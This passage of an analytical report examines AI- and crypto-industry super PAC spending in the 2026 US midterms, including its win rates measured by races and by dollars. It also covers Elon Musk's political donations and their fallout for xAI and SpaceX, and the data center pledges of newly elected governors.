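|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost by 4.5 points |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost by 5.8 |
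| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost by 3.3 |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won by 5.1 |
| Florida's 25th District | Public First | Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost by 5.1 |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First | Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) | $600,000 | Won |
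| Nebraska Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won by 6.6 |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost by about 7 |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost by 5.7 |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost by 4.2 |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost by 5.4 |
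| North Carolina's 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) | $612,000 | Won by 3.3 |

The margins for the House races and Nebraska come from early counts. Most of the sums for Montana, Florida and Nebraska are from Sataua, and most of the others are from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that favors the AI industry. Some of the money was spent in the primaries, including all the money for Buckhout and Marques. Both won their primaries, so it could count as a success in the spring and a failure in November.

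Both big networks backed candidates who lost. Gage reports that Leading the Future chose three competitive races (South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina) and lost all three. She mentions Moskowitz's victory separately, but Sataua lists his race among the most competitive. Leading the Future therefore won either none of three competitive races or one of four, depending on whether Moskowitz's is counted.

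Public First supported more candidates in contested seats, and its results differed by party. According to Gage, its Democrats won: Rutinel, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Four of its five Republicans lost: Singer, Marques, and Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas. The fifth, Ricketts, won, but his main opponent, Dan Osborn, was an independent. Public First can't claim much credit for that win, since the crypto network Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn, about 50 times what Public First spent on the race.

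WIRED judged in November that Leading the Future hadn't really affected the midterms. According to Stan's summary of WIRED's reporting, the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. WIRED's judgment seems right as far as the results go, because money in a safe seat can't have changed who won, and the network's candidates in close races lost by three to six points.

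But these figures aren't quite consistent. The $4.8 million for Graham would be nearly half of the $10 million, and adding Flint and Moskowitz would take the competitive races above half. So WIRED must have left out some of the South Carolina money, either because it went to Graham's primary runoff or because part of it came from Building the Future, which is newer but linked to the network. Estimates of that money also vary. White puts it at nearly $4.1 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in federal records.

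The remaining balance is also lower than expected. The network had $34 million on October 26 and finished with about $14 million less, although its general election spending rose by less than $3 million in that time. It may have given money to allied groups or paid large bills, or the two balances may cover different committees. The post-election filings, due on December 3, should show which.

### Fairshake's 92%

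A super PAC can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future took as its model, did this on a large scale. Its spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorted the races by how close they were expected to be.

| Fairshake's races | Won | Win rate |
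|---|---|---|
| All races, by its spokesman's count | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| Races its candidate was likely to win | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive races, including primaries | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general election races only | 1 of 4 | 25% |

White's two main groups total 84 wins in 92 races, which differs slightly from the spokesman's count but gives nearly the same win rate. Because 74 of those wins were near-certain, Fairshake would have won 80% of the races even if it had lost every competitive one.

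The win rate is much lower when measured in dollars. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. In the four competitive general election races, it spent $58.6 million on the three losers and almost $13.5 million on Ricketts, so only 19% of the money backed a winner. PaidForPolitics calculated a similar figure, 22%, for the general election spending of Defend American Jobs, Fairshake's Republican arm. The rate by races is so much higher than the rate by dollars because it gives a small buy in a safe seat the same weight as tens of millions of dollars in Ohio. Crypto groups spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats.

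A better benchmark is the number of wins expected without the money. In 2024, Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the crypto exchange Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates. Forecasts gave 27 of them at least a 90% chance of winning and another five at least 75%. If the 27 had a 95% chance each, the five 80%, and the remaining seven 50%, about 33 of the 39 (85%) would be expected to win even if the endorsements had no effect.

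### The AI networks' rates

The AI groups' rates in the close races are lower than Fairshake's headline figure. This table uses only the races and sums already listed.

| Network or group | Races won | Dollars that backed winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 4 (25%) | $0.26 million of $6.2 million (4%) |
| Public First | 2 of 4 (50%) | $0.87 million of $2.7 million (32%) |
| Alliance for a Better Future | 0 of 4 (0%) | $0 of $2.1 million (0%) |

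These percentages are sensitive to the result of a single race and to which candidates and donations are counted. If one in 23 of Annie Andrews's voters had chosen Graham instead, Leading the Future's win rate by dollars would have been 82%, not 4%. Public First's win rate by races rises from 50% to 56% if all nine of the candidates Gage lists are included. Its win rate by dollars depends heavily on whether the $3 million it gave to a group supporting Wiener is counted. With that money, 68% of its dollars backed winners.

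Backing safe candidates would improve Leading the Future's record too. If it had also backed a hypothetical 20 candidates who were certain to win, it could have reported 21 wins in 24 races, or 88%, without doing any better in races whose outcome was in doubt. It did back a safe candidate in at least one primary, in Massachusetts, where its Democratic arm spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh though he led by 15 to 20 points.

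Public First seems to have chosen candidates better than Leading the Future did, but most of the difference disappears when the candidates are sorted by party. This table uses Gage's nine races for Public First and the four for Leading the Future.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Both | 5 of 5 | 1 of 8 |

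Every Democrat in these races won, whichever network supported them, and nearly every Republican lost. Public First has the higher win rate mainly because almost half of its candidates were Democrats, compared with a quarter of Leading the Future's. One of Public First's five Republicans won and none of Leading the Future's three did, but that is too few races to draw a conclusion from.

The parties' own super PACs spent far more money, with the same pattern of results. PaidForPolitics found that only 3% of the $345 million the Republicans' Senate Leadership Fund spent on called general election races backed winners, compared with 100% of the $281.5 million spent by the Democrats' WinSenate. Because Democrats won almost everywhere, a group's win rate in November mostly shows which party it supported.

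Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which both oppose the AI industry's candidates, had the most impressive record in AI politics. All ten candidates they targeted in the general election lost, or 11 if Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted, is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

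The tenth was Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, who lost to a progressive challenger. The partisan wave can't explain his defeat, but incumbents sometimes lose to challengers from their own side for reasons unrelated to AI, and a single race can't show how much the ads contributed.

### What the networks said afterward

Public First fairly described Leading the Future's results in competitive races as "a crushing blow." Brad Carson of Public First also said "We showed our might," but that is harder to defend because the group lost its biggest primary fight, over Bores, and four of the five Republicans it backed lost in November. It had set out to build support for AI safety in both parties, and the new Congress will have fewer of the Republicans it wanted there.

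Leading the Future didn't claim to have won. Like Fairshake, it had a case to make for its wins in safe seats, but it instead described its work as a "multi-cycle effort" and said that 2028 would "show who actually cares." It has just over $20 million left, enough to keep going for a while, but it would need new donations to match what it spent this cycle.

Guardrails Alliance said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic." A win rate is a poor measure of that. A count of the candidates who refused the money or asked a super PAC to stay out of their race would be better, but none seems to exist.

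*Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article in the magazine In These Times by two organizers who canvassed for the advocacy group Make the Road Action, argues that rejecting technology companies' money helped candidates win several important races. It reports that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost. By comparison, 19% of House Republicans who ran again lost. But donors give more to members in tight races, who are also the most likely to lose, and the article doesn't compare these incumbents with others in equally tight races.

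*AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, called the elections a success for supporters of AI regulation but said it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Why a win rate doesn't measure influence

The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate general election races, or 69%, according to PaidForPolitics. Some of those candidates may have won because of the money, but many attracted it because they looked like winners. In the same election, only 44% of the outside money backed winners, because Republican groups spent heavily on races they lost. Quoted separately, the two figures could support opposite claims about whether money wins elections.

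A super PAC can also win a race and gain nothing from it. Leading the Future's spending against Bores counts as a success by either measure, but the winner, Micah Lasher, pledged to pursue the same AI regulation, according to Fortune (2026). Public First's spending counts as a failure, although Lasher may vote as Public First would like. The group lost the chance to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion," as Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress put it.

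The spending may matter more as a warning to other candidates. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White called this one of the super PACs' major aims. If a legislator drops an AI bill because of what happened to Bores, the industry gains something that won't appear in a list of election winners. Campaign Legal Center similarly argues that a super PAC's support, or the lack of it, can affect whether elected members back a bill its donors oppose.

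The threat of super PAC spending works only if politicians believe it. After the 2024 election, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career," and Fairshake took credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat that year. In 2026 crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear such spending.

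That is probably true, but Brown's loss in 2024 and his win in 2026 are both weak evidence about whether the money had an effect. He returned in the best year for House Democrats in half a century. A senator who expects to run in an ordinary year may still prefer not to have $64 million spent against them. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent only about $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had, so they still have plenty of money to threaten people with.

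Votes in the new Congress would be a better measure of influence. Researchers could compare the preemption votes of members Leading the Future supported with those of similar members who got no help. That comparison could still mislead, because the network chose many of its candidates for already agreeing with it. Members changing their position after receiving support would be stronger evidence of influence.

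Nobody knows how the races would have ended without the money. The AI groups' $79 million was about 2% of the roughly $4 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races that PaidForPolitics counted, so it probably made little difference in most places. Without her $4.8 million, Graham might have lost by more, or she might have done better, because Andrews used the money against her.

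## Elon Musk's spending and what followed for xAI

Elon Musk gave more than six times as much to the 2026 campaign as all the AI super PACs together spent on congressional races. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, owns the social network X, and founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Tests What Nearly Half a Billion Dollars Can Buy* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that no donor had ever given as much in one election cycle, apart from rich candidates paying for their own campaigns.

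### From $366 million to about half a billion

Published totals for Musk's giving differ by almost $150 million, mainly because they stop at different dates.

| Total | Runs to | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $366 million | Probably the end of September | Donations known before the October filings |
| $427.5 million | October 14 | Gifts to federal political committees |
| $445.6 million | October 14 | Also money from a nonprofit that Musk controls |
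| $474 million | Election week | Also some money missing from the October filings |
| $486 million | After the election | Apparently $445.6 million plus $40.9 million in late donations |
| $515 million | After the election | Apparently $474 million plus the same $40.9 million |

The lowest figure comes from *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (de Guzman, 2026), which reported that Musk had given $276 million of it since July. The two October 14 figures come from *Elon Musk went from ‘dark MAGA’ to ‘not MAGA’* (Sataua, 2026). The nonprofit, United States of America Inc., probably accounts for most of the $18 million difference between them. Mesa warned at the time that even the higher figure left out later gifts and money for groups that don't report to the Federal Election Commission.

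In election week, CNBC and The New York Times both put Musk's spending at $474 million, according to *Midterms* (Dina, 2026). The additional $28 million may include the $5.5 million Musk gave to Greg Abbott's campaign for Texas governor, since candidates for state office report to the state.

The filings due on December 3 added $40.9 million. *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) cites CNBC's breakdown: $37.8 million went to Musk's own super PAC in two payments late in the campaign, and $3.1 million was in-kind support (goods or services instead of cash) just after the election. CNBC's new total was $515 million. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) gives Bloomberg's total as $486 million. The two outlets seem to have added the same late donations to different earlier totals. CNBC may have counted some money twice, because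 the December filings would also include any part of the $28 million that Musk gave after October 14.

Musk's super PAC also returned $20 million to him after the election, and neither total seems to subtract that money. His net spending was therefore between $466 million and $495 million, a little less than the half billion in most headlines.

### Where the money went

Three groups received $414 million of the $445.6 million that Musk had given by October 14.

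| Recipient | What it does | From Musk |
|---|---|---|
| America PAC | Musk's own super PAC, which concentrates on getting Republicans to vote | $216 million |
| Senate Leadership Fund | The main super PAC for Senate Republicans | $168 million |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | The main super PAC for House Republicans | $30 million |
| Lone Star Liberty PAC | Supported Ken Paxton for the Senate in Texas | $10 million |
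| A super PAC in Kentucky | Supported Nate Morris for the Senate | $10 million |

Most of the money Musk gave the Senate Leadership Fund went on to Texas PAC, a group that supported Paxton. Musk gave the fund $158 million in September, and the fund gave Texas PAC the same amount. A group's filings name only its immediate donors, so anyone tracing Texas PAC's money back to Musk would have had to check the fund's filings too. On October 12, three weeks before the election, a spokesperson for America PAC confirmed the $158 million gift, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026).

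America PAC spent mostly on field work, including a large operation in Texas that the party relied on for turnout. CNBC found that the PAC had reported spending nearly $87 million for or against candidates in 44 federal races. The rest of its money presumably went to staff and to turnout work that didn't promote a particular candidate, and some of it went back to Musk.

### The Texas Senate race

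In late August, America PAC spent almost $250,000 in Texas on printed material to support Paxton and attack Talarico, The Texas Tribune reported. That was the largest share of the $800,000 it spent nationwide in its first spending of the year.

By November the sum was more than 800 times as large. Texas PAC's $158 million, Lone Star Liberty PAC's $10 million and another $47 million that America PAC spent against Talarico add up to about $215 million. Adding the $5.5 million for Abbott brings Musk's Texas money close to the $224 million CNBC counted for the state.

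Even this didn't let Paxton dominate advertising in the race. Ad spending passed $500 million, and outside groups supporting Paxton accounted for about $239 million, less than half. Talarico raised $64 million from July through September, compared with Paxton's $18 million. A campaign's dollar also buys more advertising than a super PAC's, because federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest ad rates shortly before an election, while super PACs have to pay the market price.

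Talarico's campaign had not planned to run against Musk, whom many voters admire as an entrepreneur, but the donations were hard to ignore. Talarico compared himself to David facing Goliath, while Paxton didn't talk about Musk at all. In an interview on October 19, Talarico said Musk wanted "his very own personal United States senator." In the last days before the vote, he told Texans that Musk was after their land, water and tax dollars.

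Some of Talarico's charges against Musk were better supported than others. He accused Musk of trying to buy a state park in South Texas. According to Mesa (2026), in *What a blue Texas means for Elon Musk's future*, Texas Monthly had reported that the state's park commissioners were discussing a sale of Boca Chica State Park, next to SpaceX's launch site, and that SpaceX was the potential buyer. The parks agency denied that a sale was on its November agenda. Talarico offered no evidence that Musk had traded political support for the land. Talarico also had a technology billionaire's backing, as LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman spent $16.5 million supporting him.

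The attacks on Talarico were worse. America PAC posted a debate clip that cut him off mid-sentence as he discussed the border, and X users added notes correcting it. Ads and mailers from Paxton's allies claimed Talarico wanted to ban meat.

Talarico won by 12.1 points. In his victory speech, he said voters had "sent a message to every billionaire mega donor" (quoted in Cameron, 2026, *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence*).

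### Why 44 defeats among 106 candidates looks too good

Musk backed 106 candidates in the midterms and 44 of them lost, according to a BBC count reported by Porter. That is only 42%, which seems inconsistent with descriptions of his spending as a historic waste of money.

| Measure | Share that lost |
|---|---|
| Candidates Musk backed, each counted once | 44 of 106 (42%) |
| America PAC's races with a winner by November 4 | 29 of 32 (91%) |
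| America PAC's spending on candidates | Over $80 million of $87 million (93%) |

The rates differ for the same reason that Fairshake's win rates by race and by dollar do. Paxton makes up less than 1% of the candidates in the BBC's count but about 45% of the $474 million.

Many of the 106 probably received only small checks. America PAC was active in 44 races (the match with the number of defeats is a coincidence), so at least 62 of the candidates must have had Musk's support in some other way. If he donated to them directly, he could legally give each one at most $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined. Sixty-two donations of that size would total $434,000, less than a thousandth of what he gave.

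The 93% figure is limited because it covers less than a fifth of Musk's money, and more than half of it comes from the Texas Senate race. It can't have fallen since November 4, because twelve of the 44 races had no winner on that date and their outcomes could only add to the spending on losers.

Most of the money spent outside America PAC also supported losing candidates. Texas PAC spent all of its $158 million supporting Paxton, and the Senate Leadership Fund's other spending did almost as badly. The dollar figures are the better measure of what Musk's spending achieved in November.

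### Did the money hurt Republicans?

Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic thinks the spending "may even have hurt Republicans," according to Political Wire's *$500 Million Bought Elon Nothing* (2026). Ciara Torres-Spelliscy, a law professor at Stetson University, told Cameron that this can happen because some voters are repelled when a billionaire seems to be trying to buy an election. The April 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court race is a precedent. Musk spent heavily on it, the other side made him the focus of its campaign, and its candidate won by about 10 points.

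The Texas result fits this idea. Of the nine Senate seats that changed hands, Texas moved furthest from its 2024 presidential result, by about 26 points. Paxton also did five points worse than Abbott, who received a small fraction as much support. But Mississippi moved almost 24 points without nearly as much money from Musk. Paxton also had many problems of his own, which are probably one reason he needed so much outside help.

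Talarico raised the $64 million before the size of Musk's donations became public on October 12, so his fundraising did not depend on having Musk as an opponent.

Musk's money may also have hurt Republicans simply by going to the wrong state. They lost several other Senate seats by far less than Paxton's 12 points. But nobody knew the margins in September, and the Senate Leadership Fund spent large sums in other close states without saving many seats. Ordinary political ads move so few votes that the $215 million may have had little effect in either direction.

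In *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026), the political scientist Alex Keena of Virginia Commonwealth University argues that donations matter mostly because they decide what a party talks about. On this view, Musk can lose nearly every race he pays for and still have a strong say in what Republicans do next. His 2024 donations are the best example. After he spent about $290 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans, Trump put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal spending and staff.

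That influence showed some of its limits in 2026. Musk's $10 million didn't win Nate Morris the Senate nomination in Kentucky, where Republicans chose Representative Andy Barr. Musk was also Governor Abbott's largest donor of the cycle, yet Abbott froze environmental permits and grid connections for data centers, which suggests that Musk can't steer his party on the subject closest to his AI business.

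Abbott's office oversaw more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives for Musk's companies. But Texas offers incentives to many large employers, and Musk's companies employ more than 20,000 people there, so they might have received the incentives without any donations. Musk seems to have had good access to Republicans in power but much less control over what they did when voters were angry. Democrats now run Congress and Texas's executive offices, so access to Republicans is less useful than it was.

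### What Musk said about his reasons

Musk did not give AI policy as a reason for his spending. Four days before the election, he wrote on X that a Democratic sweep in 2028 could end democracy. He predicted that Democrats would make Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia states, give legal status to everyone living in the country illegally, and enlarge the Supreme Court. He wrote that electing enough Republican senators would prevent this, and that "Other reasons are irrelevant compared to this one" (Commander, 2026, *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses*). Earlier, he had warned that the "radical left" would allow illegal immigration and fraud (SAN, *Musk backs GOP in 2026 despite Trump fallout and past third‑party talk*).

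Musk may have had reasons for donating beyond those he stated, since his companies depend on government for contracts, permits and tax breaks. But unlike Leading the Future, he didn't ask voters or candidates for a particular AI law. His defeats are therefore poor evidence that voters rejected the AI industry's program, although Talarico's supporters may well have grouped Musk with the industry's other billionaires.

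On November 18, Musk said at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, that he felt "pretty foolish about having spent so much money," but that things might have gone much worse without it. ABC News' *Musk regrets nearly $500 million midterm elections spending, says he’s not MAGA* (2026) reported that he would have spent less if he could do it again. He also distanced himself from Trump's movement, though he had called himself "dark gothic MAGA" at a Trump rally in 2024.

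Musk's regret does not mean he will stop spending. In May 2025 he said of his political spending, "I think I've done enough," and then gave more than anyone ever had. His goal was 51 Republican senators in 2029. Republicans will have 44 in January, so they would have to gain seven seats in 2028, and he may decide that this requires more money.

Stephen Voss of the University of Kentucky told Commander that Republicans have lost upper-middle-class donors and now depend more on the whims of a few very rich ones. Musk could therefore get attention by threatening to stop giving, even after a failed campaign.

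### xAI and SpaceX since the vote

xAI's fortunes now depend on SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. SpaceX's shares are publicly traded. They fell 3.8% the day after the election and Tesla's fell 3.3%, while the wider market rose. Investors may have been worried about the new government in Texas, where both companies have their headquarters, but they may equally have thought that Musk had lost influence in Washington.

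*Musk's Texas Dream Turns Into a Nightmare After Blue Wave* (Neal, 2026) describes two decisions in November that directly affected SpaceX's AI plans. In one, the commissioners of Cameron County, where SpaceX launches its largest rockets, refused to grant a ten-year property tax exemption for a planned $24 billion complex with a data center and a gas plant. SpaceX had argued that the arrangement would make the county's revenue more stable. The refusal makes the project more expensive but doesn't forbid it.

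Abbott's freeze on permits evidently didn't stop state regulators from authorizing three gas-powered facilities to serve data centers in late November, including one for SpaceX.

Neal attributes the refusal to the Democratic victory and the approvals to a rush to act before Republicans leave office, but neither explanation is certain. Officials elected in November don't take office until January, so the commissioners who turned SpaceX down were in office before the election. Permits for gas plants usually take months, so SpaceX must have applied well before anyone knew who would win.

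Most of the expected consequences for Musk's companies in Texas have not happened yet. *Democrats Crash Elon Musk's Texas Honeymoon* (Political Wire, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the incoming governor, attorney general and land commissioner are all prepared to examine his businesses more closely. Nathan Johnson, the next attorney general, said Musk would be "held to the same standards as everyone else." Johnson claimed in July that 99% of the state's broadband grants had gone to SpaceX, but the trade publication Broadband Breakfast found that the company had received less than a tenth.

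Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor on January 19, can affect future tax breaks more easily than existing ones. The governor must approve every new agreement under the state's main program for cutting school taxes on big projects. Terafab, a chip plant that SpaceX says could eventually cost $119 billion, has already cleared that process. It would pay school operating taxes on half its value for ten years per phase. It is unclear whether Hinojosa could reopen the deal. Local leaders said that Abbott's data center pause didn't apply to Terafab because the state classifies it as a chip plant.

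xAI's largest existing data centers are outside her reach. Musk's AI business runs mainly on two sites near Memphis, on either side of the border between Tennessee and Mississippi, where state and local officials decide on permits for the gas turbines that power them. Republicans kept the governorship of Tennessee, and Mississippi doesn't elect a governor until 2027. Texas matters more for what comes next. According to a Reuters report that Mesa cites, SpaceX wants to grow from 1.7 gigawatts of computing in September to 13 gigawatts in 2027, and researchers at the firm SemiAnalysis have identified new facilities at its Texas launch site.

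The change of power in Congress is less of a direct threat to xAI's federal contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department still answers to Trump, as do the antitrust officials who would review the SpaceX-Tesla merger Musk has been considering. Democrats have indicated they would scrutinize that merger closely, and they plan to investigate Musk's companies and his work at DOGE. Congress could also try to attach conditions to defense spending, but Trump could veto the bill.

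At the DealBook Summit, Musk called Hinojosa "quite moderate" and said "things will be fine in Texas," his warmest words so far about the state's Democrats, as Adkison (2026) noted in *Elon Musk*. Hinojosa had described Musk's dealings with Abbott as "in-our-face corruption." Musk has good reason to be friendly to a governor who will soon decide on his companies' applications for tax breaks, so his optimism is weak evidence of how she will treat them.

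## What the winners have pledged on data centers

Twelve winning candidates for governor, including Gina Hinojosa of Texas, support a ban or moratorium on data centers, according to a Data Center Watch count that ABC News reported. Democrats will replace Republican governors in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which have large data center markets, but each will need votes from a Republican-controlled chamber to keep many of her promises.

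### Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Hinojosa called for an immediate moratorium on new permits, to last until the legislature passes a law protecting residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists what Hinojosa wants in that law. It would end all subsidies, forbid nondisclosure agreements, require union labor, and make developers prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. A data center's water contract would become unenforceable if it threatened a community's supply. Texans would also get "a seat at the table", which could mean anything from a public hearing to a local veto.

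In Ohio, Amy Acton promised a conditional moratorium. Companies could still build data centers if they covered all their utility costs, used only union labor and met environmental standards, among other terms. They would also have to invest in their own power supply and prove that the project won't raise electricity prices, according to The Vindicator's *Ramaswamy, Acton take positions on data centers* (2026). A data center can raise wholesale prices even if it pays for its own connection, so that last condition could block nearly all projects or very few, depending on how strictly her administration interprets it. Her opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, had also promised restrictions, saying he would halt approvals until data centers gave their neighbors free electricity.

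Keisha Lance Bottoms campaigned for a statewide pause on data center construction in Georgia while officials study its effects. In a speech to legislators on December 6, she promised an executive order pausing tax incentives and said she would ask for repeal of the sales tax exemption on data center equipment. *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test* (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that she didn't mention the construction pause. Her aides say she is still committed to it. Lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland doubt that a Georgia governor can impose a statewide moratorium by executive order alone, but they think a temporary or narrower pause is possible, especially with the legislature's support.

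### What a governor can do alone

| Decision | Texas | Ohio | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| State environmental permits | Commissioners the governor appoints | Agency under the governor | Agency under a board the governor appoints |
| Electricity rates | Commissioners the governor appoints | Commissioners the governor appoints | Commissioners elected by voters |
| Zoning | Cities (counties have almost no zoning power) | Local governments | Local governments |
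| Repeal of the sales tax exemption | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
| Control of the legislature from January | Democratic House, Republican Senate | Republican | Democratic House, Republican Senate |

Greg Abbott's freeze in Texas is the best recent example of what a governor's order can do. On September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing data center permits until the companies had completed audits of their power and water use. In October, two advocacy groups found that some construction permits had still gone through an automated filing system. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and required paper applications.

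The freeze ended soon after Abbott lost. His office told the agency on November 13 that the grid operator had finished collecting information, according to Mesa (2026) in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. By November 5, 433 of 465 projects had responded, but the operator didn't plan to publish its findings until December 10.

Gina Hinojosa can impose a new freeze when she takes office on January 19. In July, her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) quoted her as saying Abbott "has the power to do it today", so she can't easily claim now that a governor lacks the authority. But she can't simply dismiss the commissioners Abbott appointed, and they may be less willing to follow her directives than his. A new freeze also probably wouldn't cancel permits issued in the nine weeks before she takes office.

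The pledge to repeal the Texas sales tax exemption has a better chance than most of the others. Joan Huffman, the Republican chair of the state Senate's finance committee, announced a repeal bill on November 9, according to Marley (2026) in *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation*. Of the 31 senators, 23 support it. Texas laws passed in the spring normally take effect on September 1, but a two-thirds vote in both chambers can make one effective immediately, and 23 senators are enough for that in the Senate.

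In 2024, when Republicans controlled both chambers, Georgia's legislature passed a two-year pause in the tax exemption for data centers, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed it (Thompson Hine). *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (Hansen, 2026) reports that Republicans blocked later attempts. Bottoms would presumably sign a bill limiting the exemption, so she needs only a few Republican senators to return to their party's earlier position.

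Acton has the least support in her legislature. Donaldson (2026) reported in *DeWine* in August that Ohio's outgoing governor, Mike DeWine, had left the decision on the state's data center tax break to his successor. The day after the election, the advocacy group Policy Matters Ohio warned that bills in the outgoing legislature could make data centers harder to regulate (Stein, 2026, *Voters want data center regulation*).

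New laws are more likely in states where Democrats will control the governorship and both chambers, such as Wisconsin. Its next governor, David Crowley, told the Associated Press that he was considering whether to require developers to disclose their water and energy use and win community support before building.

### How the main tools work

Regulators divide a utility's costs among groups of customers called rate classes, and giving data centers their own class makes it easier to bill them for the equipment they need. In 2025 Virginia told its utility regulator to decide whether the existing classes were reasonable, according to MultiState's *State Data Center Policy 101* (2025). The regulator later created a class for customers using at least 25 megawatts. A separate class is less effective in most of Texas, where regulators set charges for power lines but companies compete on the price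 of electricity.

A legislature can also write protections for other customers into law. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Next Chapter of Data Center Policy in Georgia* explains that future regulators can't soften a law, but that a law lacks the flexibility of rates regulators set themselves, which they can adjust as forecasts change.

A minimum payment contract covers the risk that a data center uses less power than planned or never opens. Ohio's regulators imposed one in July 2025, when they ordered the utility AEP Ohio to make new data centers above 25 megawatts pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 would pay for 85. Requests to connect to AEP Ohio's grid fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers had been reserving power they might never need.

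In the invented example of a utility that spent $80 million a year on a data center that never opened, a household's yearly bill rose from $1,000 to $1,400. If a contract had made the developer pay 85% of that cost, the bill would have risen only to $1,060. Such a contract works only if the developer can pay, so utilities often ask for collateral too. Neither a rate class nor a minimum payment stops data centers from raising wholesale electricity prices.

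Repealing a sales tax exemption raises money for the state but doesn't directly lower anyone's power bill. At Texas's 6.25% state rate, a company buying $1 billion of servers would owe $62.5 million, and would owe tax again on their replacements. Because these exemptions usually have no cap, their cost grows with every purchase of AI chips. When Texas created its exemption in 2013, the expected cost was nearly $15 million for 2014 and 2015, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas Senate Committee members review law on tax breaks for data centers* (2026). Ohio's exemption cost $1.57 billion in 2025, far more than the state had estimated.

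The main argument against repeal is that companies would build elsewhere. Georgia's auditors estimated that about 70% of the state's data center investment would probably have come without the tax break, because of its fiber network, reliable power and low risk of natural disasters (Georgia Recorder, 2026). According to *Where they stand* (Bunch, 2026), the state expected to forgo $2.5 billion in tax revenue in 2026. If the auditors are right, repeal would recover about $1.75 billion of that, and Georgia would lose about 30% of the investment. The loss could be smaller if Texas and Ohio also repealed their exemptions, since developers would have fewer cheap alternatives.

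A moratorium doesn't reduce the costs that existing data centers cause, and it may set off a rush for permits before it begins. Developers who already have approvals and have spent heavily can sue, so a pause on new applications is much easier to defend in court than an order to stop construction.

### Proposals in Congress

Democrats in Congress have not united behind a data center bill. Bernie Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The act would halt new construction until the government had studied the environmental and economic effects, according to McGuireWoods (2026). Both bills expire when the old Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Several Senate Democrats oppose a national halt, and Trump would almost certainly veto one.

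A tougher version of the Ratepayer Protection Act seems more likely. Congress can't easily order state regulators to adopt particular rates, but it has clearer authority over wholesale power markets such as PJM, through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Lower wholesale prices would help households that no local moratorium can. However, Trump could veto that bill too.

### Industry and investors since the vote

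OpenAI published new commitments to communities near its data centers on November 5 and asked lawmakers to write "clear rules for how the industry builds." In March, seven companies promised at the White House to pay for their own power. Companies that have made this promise should find it hard to object to rules that only enforce it, and such rules would also protect them from competitors that promised nothing. They have more reason to oppose a moratorium, which would stop them from building even if they paid in full.

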